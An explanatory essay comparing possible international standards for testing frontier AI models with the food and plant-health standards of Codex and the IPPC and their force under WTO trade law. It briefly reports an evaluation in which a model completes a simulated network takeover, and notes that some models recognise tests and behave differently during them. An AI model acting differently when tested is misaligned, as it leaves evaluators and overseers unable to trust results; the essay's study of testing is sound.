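# International standards for testing frontier AI: the food and plant models, and the states that stay outside

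## Standards, tests and the question of a shared international body

An international standard for testing AI would be a document, accepted by many countries, that sets out which tasks to give an AI model, under what conditions, how to score the results and what to report. Researchers and officials have proposed several ways for states to write such standards together for the most capable models. Two older bodies offer a pattern. The Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex) writes food standards, and the parties to the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC) adopt standards for plant health. Each has more than 180 members. Their standards are voluntary as written, but governments base their food and plant laws on them. It is an open question whether the same arrangement could work for AI testing, and what would happen to it if some powerful states stayed out.

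### Frontier models and evaluations

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so a model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for independent testers, uses the word in much the same way, for models with cutting-edge capabilities. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, hereafter the Network), a group of testing institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Some writers add danger to the definition. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) limits the term to highly capable models that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Under that definition, someone has to assess a model's dangers before knowing whether it counts as a frontier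 model, and testing is partly meant to provide that assessment.

An evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, such as answering graduate-level science questions. A propensity evaluation measures how likely it is to behave in a certain way, and a safeguard test looks for weaknesses in the measures its developer uses to prevent certain behaviour. The test can be a simple multiple-choice paper or a long practical task in which the model uses software tools and chooses its own next steps.

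The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested a dangerous capability by having AI models try to take over a simulated company network. The takeover has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. A model's score is the number of steps it completes, and each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, made by the American company Anthropic, completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22. The next best model averaged 16.

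The conclusions such a score supports depend on the test's design. The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once given access, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. It also expected scores to keep rising with a larger budget. The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, chance could explain part of the gap between the versions, but the newer one also completed a second simulated network that the earlier one had failed to complete. A result can therefore mislead if it doesn't specify the model's version.

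### Four things that people confuse

Writers on AI use "standard" loosely, sometimes for any rule or norm. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (the TBT Agreement), a treaty on technical rules for products, defines the term more strictly, as a document approved by a recognised body that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Compliance with a standard is voluntary under this definition, while compliance with a technical regulation, a document with similar content, is mandatory. The United States government's *Trade Guide* to the treaty likewise describes standards as voluntary and regulations as imposed by governments.

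Conformity assessment means checking, by test, inspection or audit, that something meets a standard or regulation. It can result in certification, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes on its page *Conformity assessment* as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so a company that wants one has to go to an outside certifier.

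Codex publishes numerical levels for pesticide residues, along with methods of sampling and analysis. These texts are standards, and a fruit grower who ignores them breaks no law. If an importing country writes a Codex level into its food law, that level becomes part of a regulation and importers must comply with it. A laboratory that samples a shipment of fruit and measures the residue is carrying out conformity assessment. If the shipment passes, an independent certifier can issue a certificate stating that it meets the requirement. The same text can be a standard in one country and law in another. FoodNavigator's *Codex Alimentarius* gives the example of HACCP, a Codex text on managing food safety, which food businesses use around the world and which many countries have written into legislation.

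The closest AI equivalent is in the European Union, though the match is approximate. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice roughly corresponds to the standard in the food example. A company that follows it decides in advance what levels of risk are acceptable, keeps its models below those levels, and documents how it does so. The regulation is the EU's AI Act. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that a company can follow the Code to demonstrate that it complies with Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. For conformity assessment, an evaluator would run the required tests, or an auditor would check the company's records against the Code. A certificate would be an independent body's written assurance that a particular version of a model had passed a particular test and, where the standard also sets a limit, had stayed within it. A major difference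 from a Codex standard is that the Code exists to serve the law of a single jurisdiction.

### Codex and the IPPC

The Codex Alimentarius Commission grew out of an earlier European body, Codex Alimentarius Europaeus, whose council proposed that two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), take over its work on food standards. According to the history that Codex Alimentarius publishes, the FAO Conference then established the Commission by Resolution 12/61, and it first met in 1963. Various organisations and authorities had been writing food standards separately, and the founders wanted to coordinate this work to protect consumers and lower barriers to trade. Codex Alimentarius' *About Codex* now lists 188 countries and the European Union as members. "Codex Alimentarius" means "food code" and also refers to the collection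 of texts, which covers hygiene, additives, residues, contaminants, labelling, test methods, inspection and certification. These texts become mandatory in a country only when it adopts them into national law.

The IPPC is a 1951 treaty to protect plants from pests, last amended in 1997. It has 185 contracting parties. Its governing body, the Commission on Phytosanitary (plant health) Measures, adopts the standards, with support from a secretariat at FAO headquarters in Rome. By the IPPC's count, there are 46 general standards on subjects such as pest inspection and wooden packaging, plus 31 diagnostic protocols and 45 treatments. The diagnostic protocols most closely resemble an AI evaluation standard, because each specifies how a laboratory should identify a pest. Joining the treaty brings obligations, but the standards are voluntary as written and give countries a basis for their own legislation.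 The system also has a certificate that accompanies a consignment of plants and confirms that it meets the importing country's requirements.

### Why governments and companies want common tests

Developers now test their own models, government institutes test the same models, and independent evaluators test them for customers and regulators. The institutes have also begun to test together. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (NAAIMES, 2025) describes an exercise led by Britain, Singapore and Japan to build better shared ways of testing AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Institutes from other NAAIMES members joined them. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

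When parties test models separately, their results are hard to compare. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) gathered results for more than 22,000 models on 2,273 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and found 31 different reporting formats. It also examined cases in which two parties had tested the same model or benchmark and got different scores. The difference came from the harness, which is the software around a model during a test (its tools, memory, prompts and limits). A reader who saw only the two scores could easily have attributed the difference to the model.

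Developers' own reports have a similar weakness. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In eight, the developers had rerun the rival models under a single setup. In 22, they had copied some or all of the rival scores from other reports, so differences in scores might come from the models, the test procedures or both. Only eight of the 40 included any third-party evaluation.

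That count leaves out the largest companies' closed models, but the same problem affects them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds that even the leading global developers share no single set of benchmarks and tend to publish results on those where their own models do well. Benchmarks with nearly identical names can be different tests. Missing scores are also a problem. Two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, have no published score on a widely used science benchmark, and outsiders cannot tell whether the developers skipped the test or withheld the result.

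These difficulties would exist within one country, but they become international because a company can build a model in one place and sell it nearly everywhere, in many languages. The AI Security Institute (2026) wants evaluation to be global for this reason. A commentary from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, complains that institutions in a handful of countries develop, evaluate and govern the most important models, while people elsewhere use them but have little say over the standards. It adds that tests from those few countries may miss how a model performs in other languages and settings. A shared test that made results comparable would not by itself answer these complaints, because it would also matter who had written the test.

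There is also a commercial motive for shared standards. ISO points out that exporters face less duplicate testing when countries harmonise conformity assessment. Under a mutual recognition agreement, countries formally accept the results of each other's tests, inspections or certificates. A developer facing separate test regimes in a dozen markets would have an interest in a similar arrangement.

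*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus that present evaluations fall short, even though the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently. Proposals for who should fill the gap vary widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one by Trager and others for an International AI Organisation, inside or outside the United Nations, that would develop standards and monitor compliance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) looks to the WTO and to the international regimes for civil aviation and shipping, but warns that AI governance cannot simply copy them. The Atlantic Council commentary takes the internet as its model and favours a federation of institutes with shared methods and no central authority.

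### The argument to be examined

The central body in the food and plant models has a smaller job than one that polices compliance. It writes the standard, and each government decides whether to make it law and how to check compliance. Four things would have to be true for this division of labour to work for frontier AI.

1. Experts can write down a test for frontier models precisely enough to share it. Two competent teams in different countries should be able to follow the document and get results that they can compare. This does not require identical conditions in every detail. The Network advises testers always to score answers in the same way, but to let prompts and settings vary where the aim is to find out the most that each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may hold back another. The document would have to say how much variation is allowed.

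2. An open intergovernmental body can write the test and update it in time. "Open" can take its meaning from the TBT Agreement, under which a body is international if at least all WTO members may join through their relevant bodies. "In time" means while the test can still tell dangerous models from harmless ones. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) raised this as a difficulty for any such organisation, given the speed of AI progress. One suggestion in the literature is that the specialist government institutes could write standards faster than the established standards bodies, though other people might see them as less legitimate authors.

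3. Some legal or commercial force will make states and developers use it. In food, part of that force comes from the WTO's agreement on food safety, animal health and plant health measures (the SPS Agreement), which names Codex texts as the benchmark for food safety. A voluntary standard that a law or treaty names in this way is a reference standard. Commercial force works through customers, who can write a standard into a contract. For AI, the premise needs a force of one kind or the other that is strong enough to outweigh the cost of testing and the temptation to skip it.

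4. The standard will still work if important states stay out. This could mean that members get reliable results from the models they test, even while models from elsewhere escape testing. It could also mean something more ambitious, that states outside the body apply the standard anyway. Uptake is the term for such actual use of a standard in a country's law or practice, whether or not the country belongs to the body that wrote it. The kind of force behind the standard matters a great deal here. A treaty obligation binds only the states that accept it, whereas a large market can demand a test from any developer that wants to sell there, including one whose own government never joined.

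## How the food and plant bodies make a standard

Codex and the IPPC make standards in much the same way. A government or committee proposes a standard, specialists draft it, members comment on it, and an annual meeting of governments adopts it. This usually takes years. Whether a similar body could keep up with AI models depends partly on which steps take the most time. Its ability to agree on any standard depends on what happens when a group of countries objects.

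### The eight steps of a Codex text

Any member of FAO or WHO can join the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which normally meets once a year and gives each country one vote. Specialised committees do most of the work between sessions, on subjects such as food hygiene, pesticide residues and spices. The country that hosts a committee appoints its chair and pays its running costs. International organisations, including non-governmental ones, can attend and speak as observers but cannot vote.

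To start a new standard, a committee or member government writes a project document. Under the 2023 edition of the Codex Alimentarius Commission's procedural manual, the document must explain what the standard would cover, why it is needed now, how it relates to existing Codex texts, what scientific advice it requires and when the work would finish. The Executive Committee, made up of the Commission's officers, regional coordinators and seven other members, then carries out a "critical review", which considers whether the proposal fits the Commission's priorities and whether FAO and WHO can supply the scientific advice. The Executive Committee also monitors the work once drafting begins, and can propose giving it more time, moving it to a different committee or cancelling it.

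The eight steps are as follows.

1. The Commission approves the work and assigns it to a committee.
2. The Codex secretariat arranges for someone to prepare a first text, the "proposed draft standard".
3. Governments and observer organisations comment on it.
4. The committee considers the comments and amends the text.
5. The Executive Committee reviews the text again, and the Commission decides whether to adopt it as a "draft standard".
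6. Governments and observers comment a second time.
7. The committee considers these comments and amends the text again.
8. After another review, the Commission decides whether to adopt the text as a Codex standard.

Members may raise a draft standard's effect on their economic interests in both rounds of comment and again when the Commission decides, so trade arguments are an accepted part of the process. The Commission can send a draft back to any earlier step or hold it at Step 8, where a finished text may wait for years.

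The Commission can shorten the process in two ways, each requiring a two-thirds majority. It can skip Steps 6 and 7, which removes the second round of comment, if the responsible committee recommends it. It can also choose an accelerated procedure at the start, which has five steps and, according to FAO's guide, only one round of comments. Acceptable reasons for using the accelerated procedure include new technology and urgent problems of trade or public health. Members also have to consider whether new scientific information is likely to appear soon, since a rushed text might need revision almost at once.

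### How long a standard takes

Developing a standard takes "several years", according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Codex Texts* page. The 2023 manual says the time frame should not normally exceed five years. Leprêtre (2025) reports that a committee proposed amendments to the paragraph containing this norm, and the Commission's *Procedural Manual 31st Edition* (2026) has revised procedures, so the current wording may differ. Some work takes far longer. According to FAO and WHO's *60 years of standards* (2023), a committee needed ten years to revise the standard for follow-up formula, a product for older babies and young children.

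The annual calendar accounts for some of the delay. Even the accelerated route will usually take a year or more, because the Commission has to approve the work at one session and adopt the text at another. A limit on a single pesticide needs no project document, since the pesticide committee keeps a priority list of substances for scientists to assess, but it still takes about two years. *Tomorrow's Food and Feed*, a law firm's blog on food regulation, describes the timetable the Commission discussed in July 2026. The committee would agree its list in September 2026, scientists would assess the substances in 2027, and the committee would consider the resulting limits in 2028. The Commission also had to approve the list, and to avoid waiting until its next session in July 2027, it let the Executive Committee approve the list in its place.

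Revising a standard normally means repeating the same procedure, and the old text stays in force until the Commission adopts the new one. The Commission can make small changes faster by adopting them directly at Step 8. These include editorial corrections and, under the 2023 manual, updates to methods of analysis and sampling. Codex can therefore replace a laboratory method much more quickly than it can rewrite the standard that relies on it. An AI body could copy this by setting general testing rules through a slow process and updating the tasks and scoring methods every year, though even yearly updates might be too slow for frontier models.

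### Experts who assess and governments who decide

Codex separates risk assessment, the scientific work of estimating how harmful something is and to whom, from risk management, which is deciding what to do about it. Independent experts assess the risks in committees that FAO and WHO convene. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) covers additives and veterinary drugs, and a separate joint meeting covers pesticides. Government delegates then decide how to manage the risks in the Codex committees and the Commission.

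A residue limit for a veterinary drug shows how the jobs fit together. The limit is the highest concentration that the Commission recommends governments allow in a food. It is based on the acceptable daily intake, the amount that the experts consider free of toxicological hazard. The Commission may set the limit lower if proper use of the drug would leave less residue in the meat and laboratories have a practical way to measure the lower level. For pesticide limits, the experts look at how much residue remains in field trials where farmers used the highest dose that national rules permit. They then compare people's likely intake with the acceptable daily intake.

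The secretariat circulates the experts' recommended limits at Step 2, so governments have the scientific advice before they start to negotiate. Delegates can decline to act on that advice, and they also influence which substances the experts examine. In 2012 they disagreed over a drug called zilpaterol. The EU and others opposed putting it on JECFA's list, arguing that the EU would block consensus on any limit and that the assessment would waste time and money. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), the American delegation's account of the meeting, says that the United States objected to prejudging a decision before the assessment was complete. FAO's legal counsel pointed out that substances meeting the criteria had historically gone on the list, and the Commission added zilpaterol.

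Besides producing a limit, an assessment helps countries that want to set their own rules and gives everyone the same facts to argue about. The EU's position was understandable if the limit is the only purpose. The AI equivalent would be a state that opposed testing models for a dangerous ability because it already knew it would reject any resulting restriction. To prevent this, a body would need rules on which tests to run that one group of members could not easily override. It would also need money for its testers. At the same 2012 session, the United States and the EU, which disagreed over zilpaterol, presented a joint paper on the expert committees' need for more funding.

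### Ractopamine and the vote of 2012

Ractopamine is a feed additive that promotes growth and keeps pigs lean. Taiwan Thinktank's *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012) counts 27 countries that permitted residues of it in meat. China, the EU and Taiwan had zero-tolerance policies. JECFA had confirmed in 2004, 2006 and 2010 that meat from treated animals was safe, according to Pig Progress' *Codex approves standard for ractopamine use in pigs and cattle*, but governments could not agree to adopt limits.

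One scientific question remained open because JECFA's estimates of how much ractopamine people would eat did not include lung tissue. A paper from the American Institute in Taiwan (2012) reports that JECFA thought lung might need a separate limit if people in China ate a significant amount of it. JECFA saw no reason to change its recommended limits for muscle, liver, kidney and fat.

From 2010 the Commission held these limits at Step 8. A group called the Friends of the Chair tried to find a compromise, but delegates at the 2011 session largely repeated their positions from the year before (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 2011). The EU complained of irregularities in the group's work and said that it had not always been transparent or neutral. The United States then called for a vote on the limits. Delegates first voted on whether to vote in secret (64 in favour, 54 against and 6 abstentions),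 then voted in secret on whether to vote on the limits at all. The limits were still at Step 8 when the session ended.

The Commission's rules require it to make every effort to reach consensus before it votes on a standard. FAO describes the chair's role as trying to reconcile conflicting arguments, which it warns sometimes takes time. If consensus fails, a simple majority of the votes cast is enough to adopt the standard. In July 2012, when the Commission was considering limits on a veterinary growth-promoting drug, Ghana requested a vote and the EU asked for a secret ballot. According to the American delegation's report, the Commission voted 92 to 41 for secrecy, 68 to 64 to hold a vote on the limits, and 69 to 67 to adopt them. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) gives the same final count and reports seven abstentions, so fewer than half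 of the 143 ballots were in favor.

The new limits were 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. They were stricter than the existing American limits, which for muscle were 30 in beef and 50 in pork, according to Food Safety News' *Codex votes 69-67 to advance ractopamine limits for beef and pork*. But the United States gained an international limit above zero, which would make it easier to challenge countries that banned all residues. The EU and eight other countries recorded reservations. Even the United States said that voting on standards should be a rare exception, though it had won.

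The dispute over ractopamine was about science as well as values. The American delegation saw it roughly as a dispute over values alone, and reported that the opposition rested mainly on consumer concerns. But the European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) said that safety concerns remained, because the EU's own risk assessment body had found too little data to propose any limits. JECFA and the European assessors had reached different conclusions about whether the evidence was sufficient. How much evidence to require before allowing something is partly a scientific question and partly a choice about caution, and the two are hard for an outsider to separate.

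The dispute over recombinant bovine somatotropin (rBST), a hormone that increases milk production in cows, involved values more openly. By the 2012 session, the Commission had held limits for it at Step 8 since 1995. Opponents raised concerns about animal health, animal welfare and possible antimicrobial resistance. The United States and other supporters replied that these issues were outside Codex's mandate and that no food safety questions remained. The Commission asked JECFA for an updated scientific review, which could help answer questions about residues or resistance but could not settle how much weight governments should give to animal welfare.

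These disputes suggest that agreement among a body's experts is not enough to produce consensus among its members. A vote can end the deadlock, but the losing countries still object, and a standard that barely half the members support is a weak basis for common practice. An AI body could face the same problem if its testers agreed that a model could carry out a cyberattack but its members disagreed about whether anyone should be allowed to sell the model.

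### What Codex produced in 2026

Close votes are unusual. The Commission adopts dozens of standards each year by consensus. At the 2012 session where it split over ractopamine, it also adopted more than 270 limits for 19 pesticides.

The Commission's session of July 2026, in Geneva, was closer to this normal pattern. About 600 delegates attended, from 119 countries, the EU and 46 observer organisations. The Commission's list of texts includes eight new ones from 2026. Five are worldwide standards, for vanilla, coriander, large cardamom, fresh curry leaves and baker's yeast. The other three are regional standards for quick-frozen dumplings and maamoul (a filled biscuit from the Near East), and guidelines on food labelling in emergencies. The Commission also updated many existing texts, including guidelines on Salmonella and Campylobacter in chicken meat, and replaced some older laboratory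 methods with newer ones.

Codex can reach consensus on a text while some members still object to it. A country can enter a reservation, which records its disagreement and lets the text go ahead. Madagascar, supported by Cameroon, entered one on the vanilla standard because it wanted more consideration of how labels should identify the country of harvest. The United States had other objections to the standard, including to a table of chemical characteristics that it thought could become a barrier to trade. The Commission also adopted the emergency labelling guidelines, although the representative of WHO, a parent organisation of Codex, saw merit in sending them back for further discussion and wanted them to exclude infant formula.

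The Commission was more cautious about new technology. The EU proposed general principles for assessing the risks of new food sources and production systems. Some members thought existing Codex guidance was adequate, while others wanted clearer definitions or feared barriers to traditional foods unfamiliar in some markets. The Commission did not approve the work but set up a group to study existing national rules and report in July 2027, so formal drafting will not start before then. A proposal for AI testing standards could easily stall at the same point, before anyone had written a test, because members would first have to agree on which systems it covered and whether existing rules were sufficient.

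### The plant health route

The IPPC begins with a call for topics, in which countries that have joined the treaty and regional plant protection organisations can propose a new standard or a change to an old one. The call is now open throughout 2025 and 2026 (IPPC, 2025). For each accepted topic, the IPPC's Standards Committee approves a specification, which sets out the drafters' tasks. In May 2025 it approved a draft specification on remote audits. The drafters' tasks are to describe what such an audit is and how it works, and to clarify the roles of the auditor and the party being audited.

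Technical experts then write the draft. The Standards Committee reviews it and sends it out for consultation. After revisions, the Commission on Phytosanitary Measures considers it for adoption at its annual session. IPPC's *Setting the standard* (2025) says the process may take up to six years.

Governments also comment on the specification, so they can correct a misconceived project before experts spend time writing the text. At the same meeting in May 2025, the Standards Committee approved draft specifications for revising the standards on plant health certificates and on inspection, and draft annexes on trade in fresh bananas and taro. The banana annex covers more than 50 pests and gives countries several ways to manage them, including treatments and inspections before export. Consultation on all these drafts was due to open on 1 July, about six weeks later.

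The two bodies also vote differently. The IPPC's members, like those of Codex, must first try for consensus, but if they fail, the treaty requires a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. Under that rule, the ractopamine limits would have needed 91 of the 136 votes for or against, and would have fallen 22 short. A two-thirds rule protects a large minority better but leaves more disputes unresolved.

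### Diagnostic protocols

The IPPC's diagnostic protocols, the laboratory instructions for identifying pests, are annexes to a general standard, International Standard for Phytosanitary Measures (ISPM) 27. Each describes the pest and the plants it attacks, how to find and collect specimens, which methods can identify them, and what records the laboratory should keep. The protocols are meant to give at least the minimum requirements for a reliable identification, so a laboratory may do more.

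The protocol for *Thrips palmi*, a tiny insect that damages vegetables and ornamental plants, shows why this level of detail is necessary. A specialist can identify an adult under a microscope but cannot reliably identify the eggs or larvae, so the protocol also includes tests of the insect's DNA. Even a competent, careful laboratory could miss the pest if it received only larvae and relied on a microscope.

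AI testers have a similar problem when a model has an ability that a weak test fails to bring out. Prompting, equipping or tuning a model so that a test shows what it can really do is called elicitation, and an AI protocol could specify which elicitation methods to use and what a negative result would mean. The comparison is limited because an insect species will still have the same physical features in ten years, while developers can change an AI model in a few weeks. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

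The way the IPPC adopts these protocols may be as useful to AI as their content. The Commission on Phytosanitary Measures has delegated the decision to the Standards Committee. Once the committee approves a protocol, member countries have 45 days to object and must give technical reasons. If nobody objects, the protocol takes effect without waiting for the commission's annual session. Drafting still takes years, but the final political step is short. Governments probably accept this because a protocol covers only how a laboratory identifies a pest, and each country still decides, within its other obligations, what to do when it finds one.

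### ISPM 15 and the wooden pallet

Insects and other pests can travel in the untreated wood of pallets and crates, whatever the cargo. ISPM 15, which the IPPC's governing body adopted in 2002, specifies how to treat the wood. In the conventional heat treatment, the wood must stay at 56 °C or higher, all the way to the core, for at least 30 continuous minutes. The standard also allows other treatments, such as fumigation with methyl bromide. That gas damages the ozone layer, so countries that avoid it can use heat and still comply.

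After the treatment, the producer marks the wood with the IPPC symbol, a two-letter country code, a number identifying the producer or treatment provider, and a code for the treatment, such as HT for heat. Only businesses authorised by the exporting country's plant protection organisation may apply the mark, and the organisation has to supervise them. Every party to the treaty is supposed to have such an organisation, and the IPPC (2024) manual on governance lists inspection and the treatment of consignments among these organisations' duties.

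When a shipment arrives, inspectors look for the mark on the packaging. They can also check for live insects and for pieces of bark larger than the standard allows. If the mark is missing or invalid, or inspectors find pests, the importing country can order treatment, destroy the wood or refuse entry. Inspectors cannot measure whether a pallet reached 56 °C months earlier in another country, so they have to trust the mark, and therefore the authority that supervised the people who applied it.

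ISPM 15 was probably easier to agree on than a ractopamine limit. Most countries both send and receive goods on wooden pallets, so their governments want protection from foreign pests as well as easy access for their own exports. Heat treatment of pallets also raises few moral objections. Where a treatment did raise a wider concern, as methyl bromide did, the standard could offer an alternative.

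A standard for testing AI might share some of these advantages if it only described how to run a test, since many governments would want reliable information about models their citizens use. The incentives are less balanced, though, because a few countries build most of the frontier models and the rest mainly import them. An importing government could in principle repeat a test if it had access to the model, but a mark from the developer's own country would be harder to trust, because the developer could change the model afterwards without leaving any sign a customs inspector could see.

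## How trade law gives a voluntary standard force

A country that ignores a Codex or IPPC standard breaks no rule of either body. But it may still be challenged under the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement), which binds every WTO member and uses those standards as a benchmark. Codex had already been writing standards for more than thirty years when the agreement took effect in 1995. An AI standards body might also start work long before a treaty backs its standards.

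### The clauses of the SPS Agreement

Article 3.1 requires WTO members to base their food, animal and plant health measures on international standards where these exist. Article 3.2 rewards conformity by treating a measure that conforms to the standard as necessary to protect health and presuming that it is consistent with the country's trade obligations. Article 3.3 lets a country adopt a stricter measure if it has a scientific justification or wants a higher "appropriate level of protection", meaning that it accepts less risk. Article 5.1 requires every country to base its measures on a risk assessment.

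Suppose a country imports pork and wants to control ractopamine. If it copies the Codex limit of 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, an exporting country that objects has to overcome the presumption that the limit complies with the treaty. If it chooses a limit of 5, it loses that presumption and needs a risk assessment that supports the lower figure. It can also set no limit without breaching the treaty.

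Article 5.7 allows a country to adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but the country must look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. A treaty on AI would need a similar rule, since governments may have to respond to a new ability before anyone has studied it properly.

Under Annex A(3), the standards that count are those of Codex for food safety, the IPPC for plant health and what is now the World Organisation for Animal Health for animal diseases. For other matters within the treaty's scope, the committee that oversees it can recognise standards from other organisations that all WTO members may join. Büthe (2008), in *The Globalization of Health and Safety Standards*, points out that this arrangement covers future standards as well as existing ones, so states gave legal weight to texts that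 nobody had yet written. Documents from the negotiations show that they understood they were delegating authority.

According to Büthe, governments gave food and plant standards force in trade law mainly to free up trade in farm products. The United States and the European Community (now part of the European Union) had quarrelled bitterly over that trade, and developing countries also wanted it to be freer. No comparable bargain supports AI testing so far, because few governments turn foreign models away for failing a test. That could change if national rules diverge and developers lose sales as a result.

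The treaty also influences governments' rules without litigation. A government planning a rule that differs from the international standard must notify other members if the rule could significantly affect their trade, and allow time for comments. An exporting country can ask for the reasons for a measure that restricts its exports. A country that doesn't use a standard as a condition for imports is supposed to say why, including whether it finds the standard too weak. These duties probably affect more rules than litigation does, and an AI agreement could copy them without creating a court.

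### Beef hormones and the words "based on"

The best-known test of Article 3 came when the United States and Canada complained to the WTO about the EC's ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. Codex had standards for five of the six hormones in dispute. The first panel of adjudicators found that the EC's measures were not "based on" those standards because the measures aimed at a different level of protection. In effect, the panel read "based on" to mean "conform to".

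The WTO's Appellate Body, which then heard appeals from panels, rejected this reading in 1998. It reasoned that a measure can build on a standard while adopting only some of its elements, and that the negotiators had presumably chosen different words to convey different meanings. The panel's reading would also have made voluntary Codex recommendations binding, and the Appellate Body would not assume that sovereign states had accepted such a heavy obligation without much clearer language.

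The ruling left governments with three choices. They can conform fully to the standard and receive the presumption, which an opponent may still rebut with evidence. They can adopt only part of the standard and lose the presumption, but the complaining country must still make the initial case against them. Or they can set their own level of protection, which the Appellate Body called an autonomous right rather than an exception to a general duty.

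The ban failed even though the EC had the right to choose its level of protection. The EC argued that its scientific justification freed it from the duty to assess risks under Article 5.1. The Appellate Body disagreed, though it remarked that Article 3.3 was "not a model of clarity", and found that the EC had no adequate risk assessment. Much of the EC's evidence concerned the cancer risk from whole categories of hormones, or from these hormones in general, rather than from the residues that remain in meat when farmers use the hormones to promote growth.

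A similar clause for AI would demand equally specific evidence. To justify restricting a particular model, a government would need results for that model under realistic conditions, not just research showing that language models can help hackers. The ruling would be more helpful to AI regulators on misuse. The Appellate Body held that the panel had made a legal error by excluding evidence about how hard it is to prevent farmers from misusing hormones. A risk assessment could therefore consider misuse, which is a large part of what frontier testing is about.

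The EC kept its ban after losing the WTO case. The United States and Canada responded with extra duties on European goods, and the parties later negotiated settlements. The ruling exposed the EC to those duties, but the WTO could not make it change its law.

### How much force this amounts to

Specialists disagree about how binding the arrangement is. Wearne, Hinder and Heilandt (2024), in *International Standards for Regulatory Deference Relating to National Food Control Systems*, write that the SPS Agreement moved Codex standards from voluntary in law to "de facto legally binding". All three have held senior posts in Codex, so they know the system well but have reason to think highly of its influence. Büthe writes that measures conforming to a standard are safe from challenge, and that a country departing from one bears the burden of proof. Both of his claims go further than the hormones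 ruling, under which the presumption in favour of conforming measures can be rebutted and the complaining country must make its case first.

Prévost (2023), in *Disciplining Health Regulations through the World Trade Organization's Agreement*, describes the WTO agreement as promoting common standards without obliging countries to adopt them. Scientific evidence can help expose protectionism disguised as health policy, but it cannot determine how much risk a society should accept. If adjudicators apply the scientific test too strictly, she argues, governments may see it as an intrusion and stop complying.

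Her argument fits the hormones dispute, where the EC accepted retaliatory tariffs rather than change its policy. She also describes what can happen when trade rules no longer restrain a country. China obstructed customs clearance for Lithuanian food after Lithuania allowed a Taiwanese representative office to open in its capital. A country with a large market could misuse an AI test in the same way, to punish a foreign developer for the policies of the developer's government. An agreed standard would make such misuse harder to disguise.

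A more basic limit, as the example of the pork importer showed, is that the SPS Agreement restrains countries that regulate but doesn't require any country to do so. Most governments have their own reasons to regulate food, because exporters want access to foreign markets and consumers everywhere want safe food. With frontier AI, the greater worry is that a government will require no testing at all, perhaps because it fears that its developers will fall behind. Trade law of this kind could encourage governments that require tests to require the same ones, but it would give a government that requires none no reason to start.

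### The TBT Agreement and the sardine case

Rules for AI would rarely fall under the SPS Agreement, which concerns pests, diseases and substances in food. If trade law applies to them, it is more likely to be through the TBT Agreement, which covers product rules in general. *Technical Barriers to Trade* (2014), a WTO guide to that treaty, lists national security, preventing deceptive practices and protecting human health or safety among the aims governments can pursue with such rules. These aims would cover most of the reasons for testing a frontier model.

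Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement requires governments to use relevant international standards, including ones that are nearly finished, as a basis for their technical regulations. Governments may decline to use a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for their purpose, for instance because of fundamental technological problems. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows the standard and serves an aim listed in the treaty is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless shown otherwise. Article 5.4 creates a similar duty for conformity assessment, so international guidance on testing methods can matter too.

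The exception for ineffective standards would matter a great deal for AI. If frontier models advanced until harmless and dangerous ones alike passed a test easily, a government could argue that the standard no longer served its purpose. The body that wrote the test would therefore have to keep it up to date to preserve its legal force as well as its scientific value.

A dispute over tinned fish settled part of the meaning of Article 2.4. An EC regulation of 1989 reserved the name "sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*. Peru exported another species, *Sardinops sagax*, and relied on a Codex standard that allowed the fish to be sold under names such as "Peruvian sardines". InforMEA, a United Nations information service on environmental treaties, describes the issue as whether a state can use a rule made outside the WTO to challenge a trade restriction.

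The EC replied that a standard counts only if the body that wrote it adopted it by consensus. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this. The TBT Agreement's definition of a standard leaves out the consensus requirement in the definition used by the international standards organisations, and a note to the treaty expressly covers documents that are not based on consensus. The Appellate Body concluded that the negotiators had omitted the requirement on purpose. In any case, nothing in the record showed that Codex had adopted its sardine standard without consensus.

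The EC lost. Just Food's *WTO confirms illegal nature of EU norms for sardine trade names* reports that the EC had also argued that only a few countries had approved the standard. The Appellate Body held that the regulation did not use the Codex standard as a basis, since it forbade a name that the standard allowed. A government therefore cannot contradict a standard and still claim to have used it, though the ruling does not require the government to copy the standard in full.

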